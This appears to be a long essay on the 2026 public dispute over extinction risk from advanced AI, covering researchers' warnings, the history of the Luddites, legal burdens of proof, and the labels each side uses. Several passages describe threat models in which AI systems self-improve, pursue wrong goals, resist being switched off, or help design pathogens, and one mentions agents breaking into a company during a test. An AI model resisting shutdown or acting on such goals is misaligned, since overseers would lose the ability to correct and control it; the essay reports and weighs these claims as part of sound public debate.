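# Luddism, science fiction and the burden of proof in arguments about advanced AI risk

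## The warnings, the Luddites and the meaning of a burden of proof

Some of the people who build artificial intelligence, and many who study it, think that future systems could kill everyone or permanently take control from humans. Some critics dispute their reasoning. Others call them Luddites, after the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, or say that they have mistaken science fiction for a forecast. These labels reflect a disagreement about the burden of proof, which is the duty to supply evidence or lose the argument. Critics who think that people have often been wrong to fear new machines want those giving the warnings to provide strong evidence before anyone acts. Those who fear the worst reply that a company building something that might kill everyone should first show that it won't.

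### The dispute in autumn 2026

The argument is decades old, but it reached a mass audience in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models. He had worked for three years there and at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. He wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. He added that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt. He had left before any of his Anthropic equity vested. His warning drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned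 'AI could kill us all'*.

The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to keep to human intentions), publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within ten years at more than 10%. The figure was his own, not an official Anthropic estimate, as Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* pointed out. Both men were talking about systems that do not exist yet. Hubinger called the risk from current models low, and Coxon told CNN that "right now there's no risk of extinction", according to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*.

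By Friday the word "panic" was in the headlines. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quoted a House Democrat who wanted to "act with urgency". On Saturday Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Noah Smith's blog, Noahpinion, quotes its central demand: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". One of Amodei's two reasons was an attack in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a test. The other was the prospect of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human help.

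Scorn soon followed from the science writer Philip Ball. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), he declared on 14 September that people who work in AI are not gurus, that most of their predictions have been wrong, and that a job in the industry makes someone a less reliable commentator on it. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), he called extinction by AI a story that the industry has imposed.

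The psychologist Steven Pinker quarrelled with Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a superintelligent system wipes out humanity with biological weapons in 2030. Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate with money at stake. Pinker declined, saying that competitive debates are a poor way to seek the truth, and Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable". Pinker (2026) took up the subject again in late November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, whose subtitle refers to "the difference between AI safety and AI doom".

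By then part of the argument had shifted to a measurable question, how much AI already speeds up AI development. Four researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They concluded on 5 November that the company's progress, as measured by scores on well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. As Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) explains, Anthropic redacted the most important data as proprietary, so few outsiders can judge the result. Later that month OpenAI published richer data on its own models and found only a small speed-up on a similar metric. The findings concern different companies, so they may both be right, but together they make a much weaker case for an imminent runaway than METR's finding does alone. Some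 people in AI safety still grew more frightened. Mother Jones quotes forecasts of disaster within six months, but adds that most of that community still thinks in terms of years.

Amodei published a second essay on 30 November. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, and would wait 14 days before using any model that "advances the frontier" to do research on improving later ones. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* noted that Amodei himself recommended 60 to 90 days. He also described halting AI progress as "infeasible and undesirable".

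Two days later, Senator Bernie Sanders declared AI a "national emergency" in the Senate and asked for much of what Amodei had ruled out. In September, he and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses the best human minds in virtually every field. The bill would also pause other advanced AI work until federal safety rules exist. Sanders said that people who call him an alarmist want the public to trust "the decency, the honesty" of the billionaires who own the AI companies (Common Dreams, *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'*, 2026).

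### The AI risk claim

All these people are arguing about the claim that advanced AI has a non-negligible chance of causing human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The usual argument for it begins with companies' efforts to build systems that outperform people at most intellectual work, including AI research. Once systems can do that research, they may improve faster than anyone can supervise. Amodei, in the Global News report, says that models cannot yet build their successors on their own but may become capable of it "in the near future". The argument also holds that nobody has a reliable way to give such a system the goals its makers intend. Hubinger said his own employer did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. A capable system with the wrong goals would have reason to gather resources and stop people from switching it off, since both help with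 nearly any goal. Coxon adds that competition makes companies less cautious, because each believes that nobody else will act responsibly.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that to become very dangerous, an AI "just needs to surpass enough" human capabilities, not all of them, as quoted by CBS News.

Sceptics often ask how software could kill anybody. Smith, in Noahpinion, thinks this is a good question that AI researchers neglect, and his answer is engineered viruses. In his scenario, a rogue system, or an angry teenager with a superintelligent assistant, designs a pathogen and orders it from a grey-market laboratory. Smith acknowledges that many biologists doubt even a superintelligent designer could do this without much better biological data. He urges readers not to listen to them because, he says, experts mistake what is hard for humans for what is hard in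 general. If he is right, that is a reason to trust the biologists' confidence less, but it isn't evidence that the virus is feasible. Ball gives similar advice about AI researchers, so a reader who followed both men would discount the experts in both fields.

People who call the chance "non-negligible" differ a good deal on its size, known in slang as p(doom). Hubinger puts it at over 10% in a decade. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, has said 10 to 20%, according to Common Dreams. Pinker reports that Alexander has ventured between one in five and one in three. Smith cites a 2024 paper by Katja Grace and colleagues, who surveyed thousands of AI researchers. The median answer was between 5 and 10%, depending on how the question was phrased, and the average was between 15 and 20%, which suggests that a minority gave much higher numbers. All these figures are judgements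 rather than calculations from past cases, such as an insurer would make, and the people who offer them do not always have the same event or period in mind.

### Three questions in one argument

Public debate about AI risk tends to conflate the questions of whether the danger is worth studying, whether it is real, and whether it justifies restricting AI development. Brookings' *Is the AI existential threat real—and can regulatory action prevent it?* (2026) joins two of these questions in its title.

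Each needs a different kind of answer. Studying the risk takes few resources, so someone who puts it at one in a thousand can still want a few hundred people working on it. Whether the danger is real is a matter of fact, or at least of probability, and no law follows from it directly. A restriction has drawbacks of its own and may also fail. The main objection to a slowdown that Smith came across in September was that Chinese companies would overtake the American ones. This may be a good reason to oppose a slowdown, but it has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous, and someone who put the risk at 20% could consistently raise the same objection.

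The positions people took in 2026 do differ along these lines. Amodei thinks the danger is serious but rejects a halt. Sanders grants that his critics may be right about AI developing safely, but would ban superintelligence anyway, according to IBTimes UK's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'*. Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, a physicist at the University of New Hampshire, denies the factual claim: "There is no risk superintelligence is coming", she wrote in a post that Common Dreams quotes. She locates the danger in the people who control the software. Ball's complaint about distraction goes further, since it implies that the subject deserves less attention than it already gets.

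Blurring the questions suits both camps. A critic may show that nobody has proved the danger, then act as if nobody needs to examine it. This is dismissal, which rejects a claim as unworthy of examination, whereas rebuttal gives reasons that bear on whether the claim is true. A campaigner may show that extinction is possible, then act as if that justified a ban.

### Who the Luddites were

The most familiar dismissal takes its name from a short, violent episode in English industrial history. In March 1811 framework knitters in Nottinghamshire, who made stockings on hand-worked knitting frames, began to break frames in the workshops of employers they had quarrelled with. The frame was more than two hundred years old, and the knitters earned their living on it. They objected that hosiers were cutting piece rates, hiring workers who had served no apprenticeship, and selling "cut-ups". These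 were stockings cut from a wide piece of knitted cloth and sewn together, which fell apart and gave the whole trade a bad name.

In 1812 machine-breaking spread north. The croppers of the West Riding of Yorkshire finished woollen cloth by trimming its raised surface with heavy hand shears. The work was skilled and well paid, but a new machine, the shearing frame, could do it with far fewer men. In Lancashire crowds attacked steam-powered looms. Letters and proclamations went out in the name of General Ludd or King Ludd, who never existed. One story traces him to Ned Ludd, a boy who smashed a knitting frame after a whipping. *Raging Against the Machine*, an episode of the history podcast Historical Blindness, retells the story and warns that nobody can confirm it.

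According to the podcast, the government sent more than 10,000 soldiers. In March 1812 Parliament passed the Frame Breaking Act, which made destroying a stocking frame a hanging offence. Lord Byron had opposed the bill in his first speech in the House of Lords, describing the poverty of the knitters he had seen around Nottingham. In January 1813 the authorities at York hanged seventeen men, three of them for murdering a mill owner. Scattered attacks continued until 1816.

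The historian Eric Hobsbawm gave the best-known explanation of why workers broke machines they didn't object to. In his 1952 essay *The Machine Breakers*, he called the practice "collective bargaining by riot". The law banned trade unions at the time, and workers scattered over hundreds of small workshops could hardly organise a strike, but they could threaten an employer's property until he gave way. English workers had been doing this since the late seventeenth century, long before the Luddites.

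Hobsbawm's reading fits Nottinghamshire very well. Bands of knitters there often smashed the frames of hosiers who had cut their rates but left alone identical frames belonging to hosiers who had not. It fits the croppers less well, because they wanted the shearing frame gone, whatever its operator was paid. But even they objected to one machine, for a definite reason. They were right about its effect on them, since their trade had all but disappeared within a generation. Historical Blindness describes the Luddites more generally as artisans who had long worked with machinery on a small scale and who resented losing their independence and their work.

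By the middle of the twentieth century, the word "Luddite" was no longer tied to disputes over wages and stockings. C. P. Snow, a physicist and novelist, called literary intellectuals "natural Luddites" in his 1959 lecture *The Two Cultures*, meaning that they had never tried to understand the industrial revolution, much less accept it. His usage is close to the modern insult, which describes anyone who opposes technology as such.

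Some writers have since adopted the name. The psychologist Chellis Glendinning published notes towards a neo-Luddite manifesto in 1990, and its first principle was that neo-Luddites are not against technology. In *Blood in the Machine* (2023), the technology journalist Brian Merchant retells the Luddite uprisings as a fight over who owns the machines and who profits from them. He compares the frame-breakers with today's gig and warehouse workers, and calls himself a Luddite with some pride. A Luddite in Merchant's sense objects to how employers use machines, and need not have an opinion on whether AI could end the human race.

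### Technophobia as a measurement and as an insult

The word "technophobia", meaning fear of or aversion to technology in general, also has two senses. Psychologists took it up when computers were arriving in offices and schools. The Americans Larry Rosen and Michelle Weil measured it with questionnaires about anxiety over present or future computer use, negative attitudes to computers and their effect on society, and self-critical thoughts while using a computer or expecting to use one. In 1995 they published a comparison of university students in 23 countries, which showed wide differences between the countries. Technophobia in this sense is a matter of degree, and researchers can measure how much of it a person has.

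In polemics, nobody uses a questionnaire to check whether an opponent is a technophobe. Someone who calls a person a technophobe for accepting the AI risk claim is asserting that the belief comes from aversion and that the aversion extends to technology in general. Both assertions can be tested, and a man who had spent three years training language models would probably not score high on a scale of computer anxiety. Even a high score would not settle much, since a person who dislikes all machines can still be right that one of them is dangerous.

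### Burden, standard and presumption

Courts have to reach decisions without certainty, and the terms lawyers use for doing so are useful elsewhere. A man on trial in England for assault is presumed innocent. A presumption is a position that stands until evidence displaces it. The prosecution bears the burden of proof, so if it fails to make its case, he is acquitted, even if he says nothing in his defence. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be. To convict, the jury must be sure of his guilt or, in the older phrase, find it proved beyond reasonable doubt. If the victim sued him for damages, the judge would only have to find the claim more likely true than false, so evidence too weak to convict him might still be enough for the victim to win.

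The burden of proof has two parts, a duty to produce evidence and a duty to persuade. The prosecution must first produce enough evidence for a reasonable jury to convict. If it can't, the judge stops the trial before the defence has to answer. Otherwise, the prosecution must still persuade the jury, which may acquit even when the evidence could support a conviction.

The two duties can also fall on opposite sides. Suppose the accused says he was defending himself. He must point to some evidence of this, such as a witness who saw the other man swing first, or the jury will not consider self-defence. He does not have to prove it. Once the evidence is before the court, the prosecution must make the jury sure that he was *not* acting in self-defence.

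This distinction clarifies much of the dispute over AI. The question of whether the danger is worth studying resembles the duty to produce, which requires enough evidence for a reasonable person to take the claim seriously. The question of whether the danger is real resembles the duty to persuade. Someone who warns of the danger may therefore have enough evidence to deserve a hearing but not nearly enough to win the argument. A critic who replies "you haven't proved it" is asking for proof that nobody should require before hearing the warning.

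A juror may think a defendant is probably guilty and still have to acquit him, so an acquittal doesn't establish innocence. Similarly, a lack of proof that AI will cause a catastrophe doesn't settle how likely one is. Those who warn of one have lost the argument only under a rule that puts the burden of proof on them, and someone would have to defend that rule.

A restriction on AI development, imposed before anyone knows the facts, looks more like an interim injunction than anything in a criminal trial. An interim injunction is a civil court's order to stop doing something until the case comes to trial. An English judge usually asks whether there is a serious question to be tried, then weighs the harm of wrongly stopping the defendant against the harm of wrongly letting him continue. The applicant does not have to show that he will probably win at trial.

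The law assigns these burdens before a trial begins, but nobody has assigned them in the dispute over AI, and each side tends to assume whichever assignment suits it. Sanders compares AI to unsafe toys and contaminated restaurant food, which the authorities take off the market, and he wants AI developers held back until safety rules exist. Ball thinks most of the industry's predictions have been wrong, and he would presumably leave the burden with the people who predict the end of the world.

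## Calling those who warn Luddites, cultists or lobbyists

Critics dismiss warnings of an AI catastrophe by saying that the people who give them hate technology, belong to a cult, or want laws that will hurt their competitors. This is one way to keep the burden of proof on those who warn. These accusations don't show whether a warning is right, but they may still help a listener judge how much weight to give the speaker's word.

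### Ten years of accusations

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, set up an annual Luddite Award for the year's worst anti-technology ideas. ITIF (2016) announced on 19 January that the 2015 prize had gone to "a loose coalition of scientists and luminaries" who had raised alarms about AI. They received 27% of a public vote against nine other nominees, including campaigners for a ban on "killer robots" and the states and towns that had banned red-light cameras.

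ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, did not think the label was true of the award's most famous winners, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. He asked whether either man was personally a Luddite and answered, "No, of course not." He called them pioneers and remarked that hardly anyone invested as much as Musk in advancing AI research, but he said they had given "aid and comfort" to a growing neo-Luddite impulse. He worried that talk of doomsday would frighten policymakers and that AI research would lose support. He may have been right, but such talk could frighten policymakers whether or not the danger was real.

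The previous year's winners, for 2014, were the state governments that had stopped Musk's company Tesla from selling its cars directly to buyers, according to ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those "Luddite" Awards*. The blog post is critical of the awards.

In 2020 the think tank criticized an open letter to European policymakers from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with threats to human survival. The signatories presented themselves as supporters of AI with some worries about it. ITIF's *EU Policymakers Should Ignore AI Concern Trolls* called this a popular tactic among alarmists and said their reasoning was as flawed as that of people who proudly call themselves neo-Luddites. It added that if they really thought AI was so dangerous, they should ask governments to stop funding AI research at universities. This left the signatories no way to clear themselves, since they would have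 been called neo-Luddites if they had asked for a halt and were called insincere because they hadn't.

The article did also offer a reason that bears on the truth of the warnings. Current systems found only statistical correlations, it argued, and were very unlikely to come anywhere near intelligence in the foreseeable future. Anyone could wait and check. As a forecast of what such systems would be able to do, it has aged badly: by September 2026 Claude was reportedly responsible for more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*

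The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen widened the attack in June 2023 with an essay called *Why AI Will Save the World*. SiliconANGLE (2023) paraphrased him as arguing that Luddites appear with every new technology and spread a moral panic. Andreessen (2023) divided those behind the AI panic into "Baptists" and "bootleggers". The economist Bruce Yandle had coined the phrase to describe support for laws against selling alcohol, which Baptists backed out of conviction and bootleggers backed because the laws removed their legal competitors. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists sincerely believe that AI will destroy the world, while the bootleggers are executives who want regulation to keep out smaller rivals. He added that anyone who receives a salary or grant for spreading AI panic is probably a bootlegger too. He also called the AI risk movement a cult. He said he would not normally question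 people's motives, but thought their position extreme enough to justify it.

A month later, on a podcast, he said that big companies wanted "a government-protected cartel". Fortune (2023) asked his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, which companies he meant, and a spokesperson declined to give examples.

Yandle's theory explains how a law gets passed when moralists and profiteers both want it. It doesn't establish whether alcohol is harmful. Bootleggers may profit from a justified ban, so Andreessen would need another argument to show that AI regulation is unjustified.

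In private lectures in San Francisco in autumn 2025, Peter Thiel, another investor, put the charge in religious terms, saying that the Antichrist of the 21st century would be a Luddite who wants to stop all science. According to newspapers that obtained recordings, his examples included the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of superintelligent AI for more than twenty years. The label fits Yudkowsky poorly, because he helped found his research institute in 2000 to build superintelligence and only later concluded that it would probably kill everyone.

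By then politicians in Washington had adopted the bootlegger theory. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recalls that in February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety", and suggested that companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush future competitors. In October David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator serves the industry it is supposed to control.

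Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay revived all of these accusations in September 2026. President Trump first blamed unidentified "negative forces" (WYSO, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). By Monday 14 September he was writing of a "sick conspiracy", and he told a conference by telephone that fears of an AI takeover were a "hoax". He put them in the same category as the Russia investigation, climate change and his own impeachments (Basu, *I am the Hoax Buster*, 2026). Sacks and the other hosts of the *All-In* podcast suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the coming elections. Two days later, Sacks suggested that somebody had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation (Hallas, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, 2026). The investor Brad Gerstner complained of "hyperbolic scare tactics" that he thought concealed a political agenda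 (CBN, *'Whole Thing Is a Hoax'*).

Shyam Sankar is the chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments and armed forces. In an interview that Fox News posted on 16 September, he blamed effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and called it "a religion, a cult-like belief, a doomsday cult". He said its followers had prophesied the end of humanity since the early 2000s, and that their prophecies had "no rooting in a technical reality". Townhall (2026) quoted him at length and with approval.

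A CNN headline about the end of humanity gave one official's answer as "OK, 'doomer'", a play on the insult "OK, boomer". *AI and the end of humanity?*, a blog post by Sugata AI, reused the headline but misread it as news that a Trump official had become a doomer.

Not everyone in the administration spoke this way. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, called Amodei's essay a "very thoughtful letter" and backed its proposal to place independent observers inside AI companies, according to News' *White House economic adviser downplays market risks from AI safety warnings* (2026). He compared the observers to bank supervisors.

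The same person can hardly deserve all three labels. A Luddite wants to get rid of the product that a lobbyist hopes to sell, and a cultist believes in the catastrophe that a lobbyist need only pretend to believe in. Different people may deserve different labels, as Andreessen allows when he distinguishes Baptists from bootleggers.

### How much a warning is worth

The accusations share the suspicion that these people would warn us whatever the facts were. If that is true, their warnings carry no information and a listener can ignore them. This is a good argument, and simple arithmetic shows how much it proves.

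Suppose a woman thinks there is a 5% chance that a danger is real. She then hears a warning from a man who would speak up 95% of the time if the danger were real and 90% of the time if it were not. In 10,000 such cases, the danger would be real in 500, and he would warn in 475 of them. It would not be real in the other 9,500, and he would warn in 8,550 of those. Only 475 of his 9,025 warnings, or about 5.3%, would be true, so she learns almost nothing from hearing one.

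Now suppose she hears the same words from someone who would warn 60% of the time if the danger were real and 10% of the time if it were not. In 10,000 cases he would give 300 true warnings and 950 false ones, so hearing him should raise her estimate from 5% to 24%. The two warnings differ in their likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. The ratio is about 1.06 for the habitual alarmist's warning and 6 for the more selective man's.

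A critic can establish no more than this by showing that someone is an alarmist. If the woman had taken the alarmist for a selective man and later discovered her mistake, she should go back from 24% to 5.3%. She should not go to zero, because her original 5% rested on other grounds, which his unreliability does not weaken. His warning would be evidence of safety only if he were more likely to warn when there was no danger than when there was. His silence should lower her estimate to about 2.6%, because he so rarely keeps quiet.

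The cult charge matters most when there are many warnings. Warnings from two selective people who had reached their views independently would raise her estimate from 5% to about 65%. If the second had picked up his opinion from the first, her estimate should stay at 24%, where the first warning left it. If true, Sankar's claim that one ideology "has taken over the minds of our researchers" would be a good reason to count hundreds of worried employees as a handful, but not to ignore them altogether.

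The same applies to reassurance. The Los Angeles Times' *'It's going to be fine'* (2026) reports that when reporters asked Trump about Coxon's warning, he told one of them, "We'll always have something to stop them. We'll have a little gear. Boom." If he would say this whatever the laboratories had found, his confidence is not evidence about their findings.

Nobody knows the real rates for any of these people, so a critic who thinks they would warn regardless has to look at how they behave. Some of them do warn selectively. Hubinger and Coxon both played down the risk from current models, which a compulsive alarmist would be unlikely to do. Geoffrey Hinton spent most of his career developing neural networks, the technology behind today's AI, and began to warn the public about extinction only in 2023, after deciding that he had underestimated how soon machines might surpass people. Sankar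 is right, however, that others held the belief long before today's systems existed, so they can't have got it from evidence about those systems. It would be fair to ask them what evidence would have changed their minds.

All this concerns testimony, where a listener relies on someone's word, but she can examine an argument for herself. A critic can refute Hubinger's remark about the missing alignment plan by producing a plan, whether or not Hubinger belongs to a cult. Attacking the speaker instead of the argument is the ad hominem fallacy, and much of what Trump and Sankar said in September is a plain example of it.

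But people cannot always check what AI companies say. Because Anthropic redacted parts of the METR study, outsiders have to take a good deal on trust. Sacks conceded this when he told Altman and Amodei, "I don't see what you see in the lab", according to WYSO. It is therefore reasonable to ask about motives, and a company can publish more if it wants the questions to stop.

### Whether the people who warn dislike technology

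Surveys of AI researchers are one way to test whether the people who warn about AI are technophobes. Smith cited the risk estimates from the largest survey that asked about extinction, by Katja Grace and colleagues. In autumn 2023, Grace and her colleagues questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading AI journal. About 15% of those invited took part.

One question asked the researchers to suppose that machines would eventually do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% among five outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", with extinction as an example of the worst. About 68% thought that good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, yet 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. This group, about a third of all respondents, worked on AI for a living and expected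 it to turn out well, but still accepted something like the AI risk claim. Similarly, 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome.

General aversion to technology cannot explain this pattern. If it did, the people who think extinction possible would also expect AI to do more harm than good, and a great many of them don't. But AI researchers are unlikely to be technophobes, so their answers can't show why members of the public are afraid. Researchers who worry about AI may also have been more willing to reply to the survey. The answers date from 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release.

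Researchers have not always been this worried. In 2009 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main American society, reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control (quoted in Yampolskiy, 2021, *AI Risk Skepticism*). One panel is not comparable with thousands of survey answers. But if opinion in the field did shift as the machines improved, that counts against the idea that researchers would have warned of danger however capable the machines were, unless they were only following a fashion.

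For a 2025 study of why experts disagree about AI risk, Severin Field surveyed 111 of them. He found that they fell into two groups, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. The groups disagreed about what kind of thing AI will be, and a person could take either side without any particular feelings about technology. About 78% of the experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that a system with almost any goal would resist being switched off.

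The least worried experts in Field's survey also knew the least about such ideas. Field suggests that explaining them better would help. It might, but people who think a subject is nonsense seldom read much about it, and a survey taken at one time can't show whether the experts' lack of knowledge caused their lack of worry or resulted from it. The sample of 111 is also too small to support firm conclusions about the whole profession.

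One reply is that some of those who warn really do want to ban things. Sanders would ban superintelligence by law. According to the Los Angeles Times, leading figures in the field have proposed a moratorium on the computing power used to train the most advanced models, so that researchers have time to learn how they work. The Dossier, a newsletter hostile to all of them, lists further demands. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants an international agreement that would gather AI chips into declared facilities, monitor their use and restrict some kinds of research. The British campaign ControlAI wants Parliament to prohibit superintelligent AI. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked for a pause in training the most powerful systems.

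These measures would be drastic. MIRI's plan would put a great deal of ordinary computing under official supervision, which The Dossier can fairly call a concentration of power, and the plan's supporters owe the public a strong case for it. But they object to one technology for a stated reason, so they are more like the Yorkshire croppers, who wanted a single machine gone, than like someone who hates all machines. "Luddite" in its historical sense suits them fairly well, but the modern insult doesn't, because they may be happy with every other machine.

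### Who profits from alarm and who from calm

Suspicion of AI companies' motives is not confined to the right. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told Motherboard that it looked like "a media stunt" that made the companies' technology seem far more powerful than it was and drew attention away from the harm it was already doing. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at Hugging Face, called it a "misdirection of public attention". Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses 'Risk of Extinction'* quotes both.

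Bender and Luccioni think that alarm works as publicity. Sacks and Vance think that it wins favourable laws. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* makes the same argument, under a headline saying that Amodei's fears "conveniently crush his competition". Sacks has since offered another motive. In September he told the heads of the laboratories that they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack, and that they should stop pretending they wanted to slow down out of pure altruism. This is the most plausible of the three motives, but it is hard to reconcile with the rest of what he says, because a company fears liability for a damaging attack only if it thinks its product might cause one.

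Alarm about AI does not seem to have been good publicity for the companies in September 2026. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described them as "in full panic" over public hostility to AI and afraid that both parties would rush to stop it before the election. The Indian Express' *'A sick conspiracy'* (2026) reported that share prices fell on the Monday after Amodei's essay, on news that AI growth might slow. Altman said he would put off OpenAI's stock market listing until at least 2027 because of safety concerns. Anthropic, however, went ahead with its own listing on 19 November, after two months in which its staff had talked openly about extinction. It raised $81.3 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Mint. The talk evidently did not put investors off, but it is impossible to tell from the price whether it attracted any of them.

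The regulatory version of the theory is harder to test. A company seeking capture would presumably ask for rules that burden its rivals more than itself. Amodei promised that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators before anyone else had to, which looks like the reverse, although a rich company can bear such costs more easily than a start-up. In 2025 Sacks complained that Anthropic was driving a frenzy of state regulation, but the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works to reduce the risks of AI, alleges that Anthropic tried to weaken bills in California and New York. A company might do both, by supporting regulation in general and then arguing for a version it can accept. But if support for a bill and resistance to it both count as evidence of capture, the theory can explain anything the company does.

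Employees who speak out are in a different position from their employers. Coxon gave up equity in Anthropic two months before it went public. People seldom give up so much money to say something they don't believe, so his resignation is decent evidence that he is sincere. That answers Sacks but not Sankar, since members of cults give up their money too. Coxon also said that executives tone down their fears for the press and express them more strongly in private. A publicity campaign would require the opposite, but we have mainly his word for this. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees are generally more worried. He said the companies persist because of "a mixture of commercial incentives" and the belief that they are racing less responsible rivals, according to TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026). His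 explanation describes people who may be both frightened and well paid.

The people who call for calm also have interests. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) pointed out that early investors in AI such as Andreessen are among those who stand to gain most from it. Palantir sells AI products, and its technology chief wants Americans to see AI as a source of prosperity.

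In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026), Tyler Johnston tried to trace these interests through the online reaction to Coxon's resignation. Using AI tools and keyword searches, he collected more than 10,000 tweets and identified dozens of accounts that attacked the people giving warnings. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left" and criticising METR. All nine had been around for some time, and each rose sharply right after the resignation. Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the White House, to Andreessen Horowitz, or to political groups that the industry supports, including Leading The Future.

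This shows that people with money at stake were heavily involved, but not that they organised the reaction. A viral warning would make many critics post at the same time even if nobody coordinated them. Johnston chose accounts because they were promoting the attacks, so we can't use his sample to estimate what share of all sceptics have ties to the industry. Some of the most frequent posters had no ties that he knew of, and a few were on the left. He is not a neutral observer either, as he founded the Midas Project, which campaigns against the conduct of AI companies. He grants that the groups publicising AI risk are numerous and well funded, and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism. He concludes that the accusation "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets".

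He seems to be right, so the accusation is much less useful. A reader who ignores everyone with a stake in AI will have few people left to read. Even the Platformer article that recounts what Vance and Sacks said opens by disclosing that its author's fiancé works at Anthropic.

### Labels for the sceptics

People who warn about AI risk also call their opponents names. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, collected insults that sceptics had directed at his colleagues by 2021, including "luddite", "paranoid", "technophobic", "crypto-religious" and "AI weenies". He then called the most extreme of those sceptics "AI risk deniers", a phrase he had first used in 2015, and compared them to people who deny climate change. He also devoted a section to their conflicts of interest, citing the tobacco and oil companies as precedents. People who take the risk seriously also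 call their opponents "shills", accusing them of self-interest just as they are themselves accused of being bootleggers.

"Denier" implies that the claim being denied is established. Yampolskiy appeals to the scientific consensus of the AI safety community, but most of its members joined because they were already worried, so their agreement is unsurprising. He partly admits the problem. He insists on "denial" for risks from existing systems, but accepts "skepticism" as a reasonable word for future superintelligence, because the evidence is weaker and nobody can yet test such systems. His paper would have been fairer if he had kept to this distinction throughout.

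His argument is stronger when he says that AI researchers' salaries, reputations and stock options give them reasons to think their work is safe. Andreessen makes the same kind of point about salaried safety researchers. Both are reasonable grounds for being cautious about what a person says, but neither shows that the person is wrong.

Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, was more careful in a 2018 paper on the political use of scepticism about superintelligence. He separated intellectual scepticism, which aims at the truth, from politicised scepticism, which has other aims, and judged that most of what he saw at the time was honest debate. He also predicted that companies with profits to protect might promote doubt, as tobacco and fossil fuel companies had done. They would find this easy, he thought, because the subject is so uncertain and many experts were already sceptical. Johnston's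 findings fit the prediction. But Baum's reasoning also implies that such companies would be amplifying experts who sincerely hold their views, and those experts are not dishonest just because someone wealthy shares their work.

In November 2026 some people who warn about AI made the lobbying charge against Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety published the MisAnthropic Statement the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. At least 80 researchers, executives and academics signed it, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). They accused the company of undercutting its own safety pledges, lobbying for "self-serving regulation" and racing to build the self-improving AI that it warns about. Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, added that Anthropic's leaders talk about extinction in public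 while boasting to investors about their lead in self-improvement.

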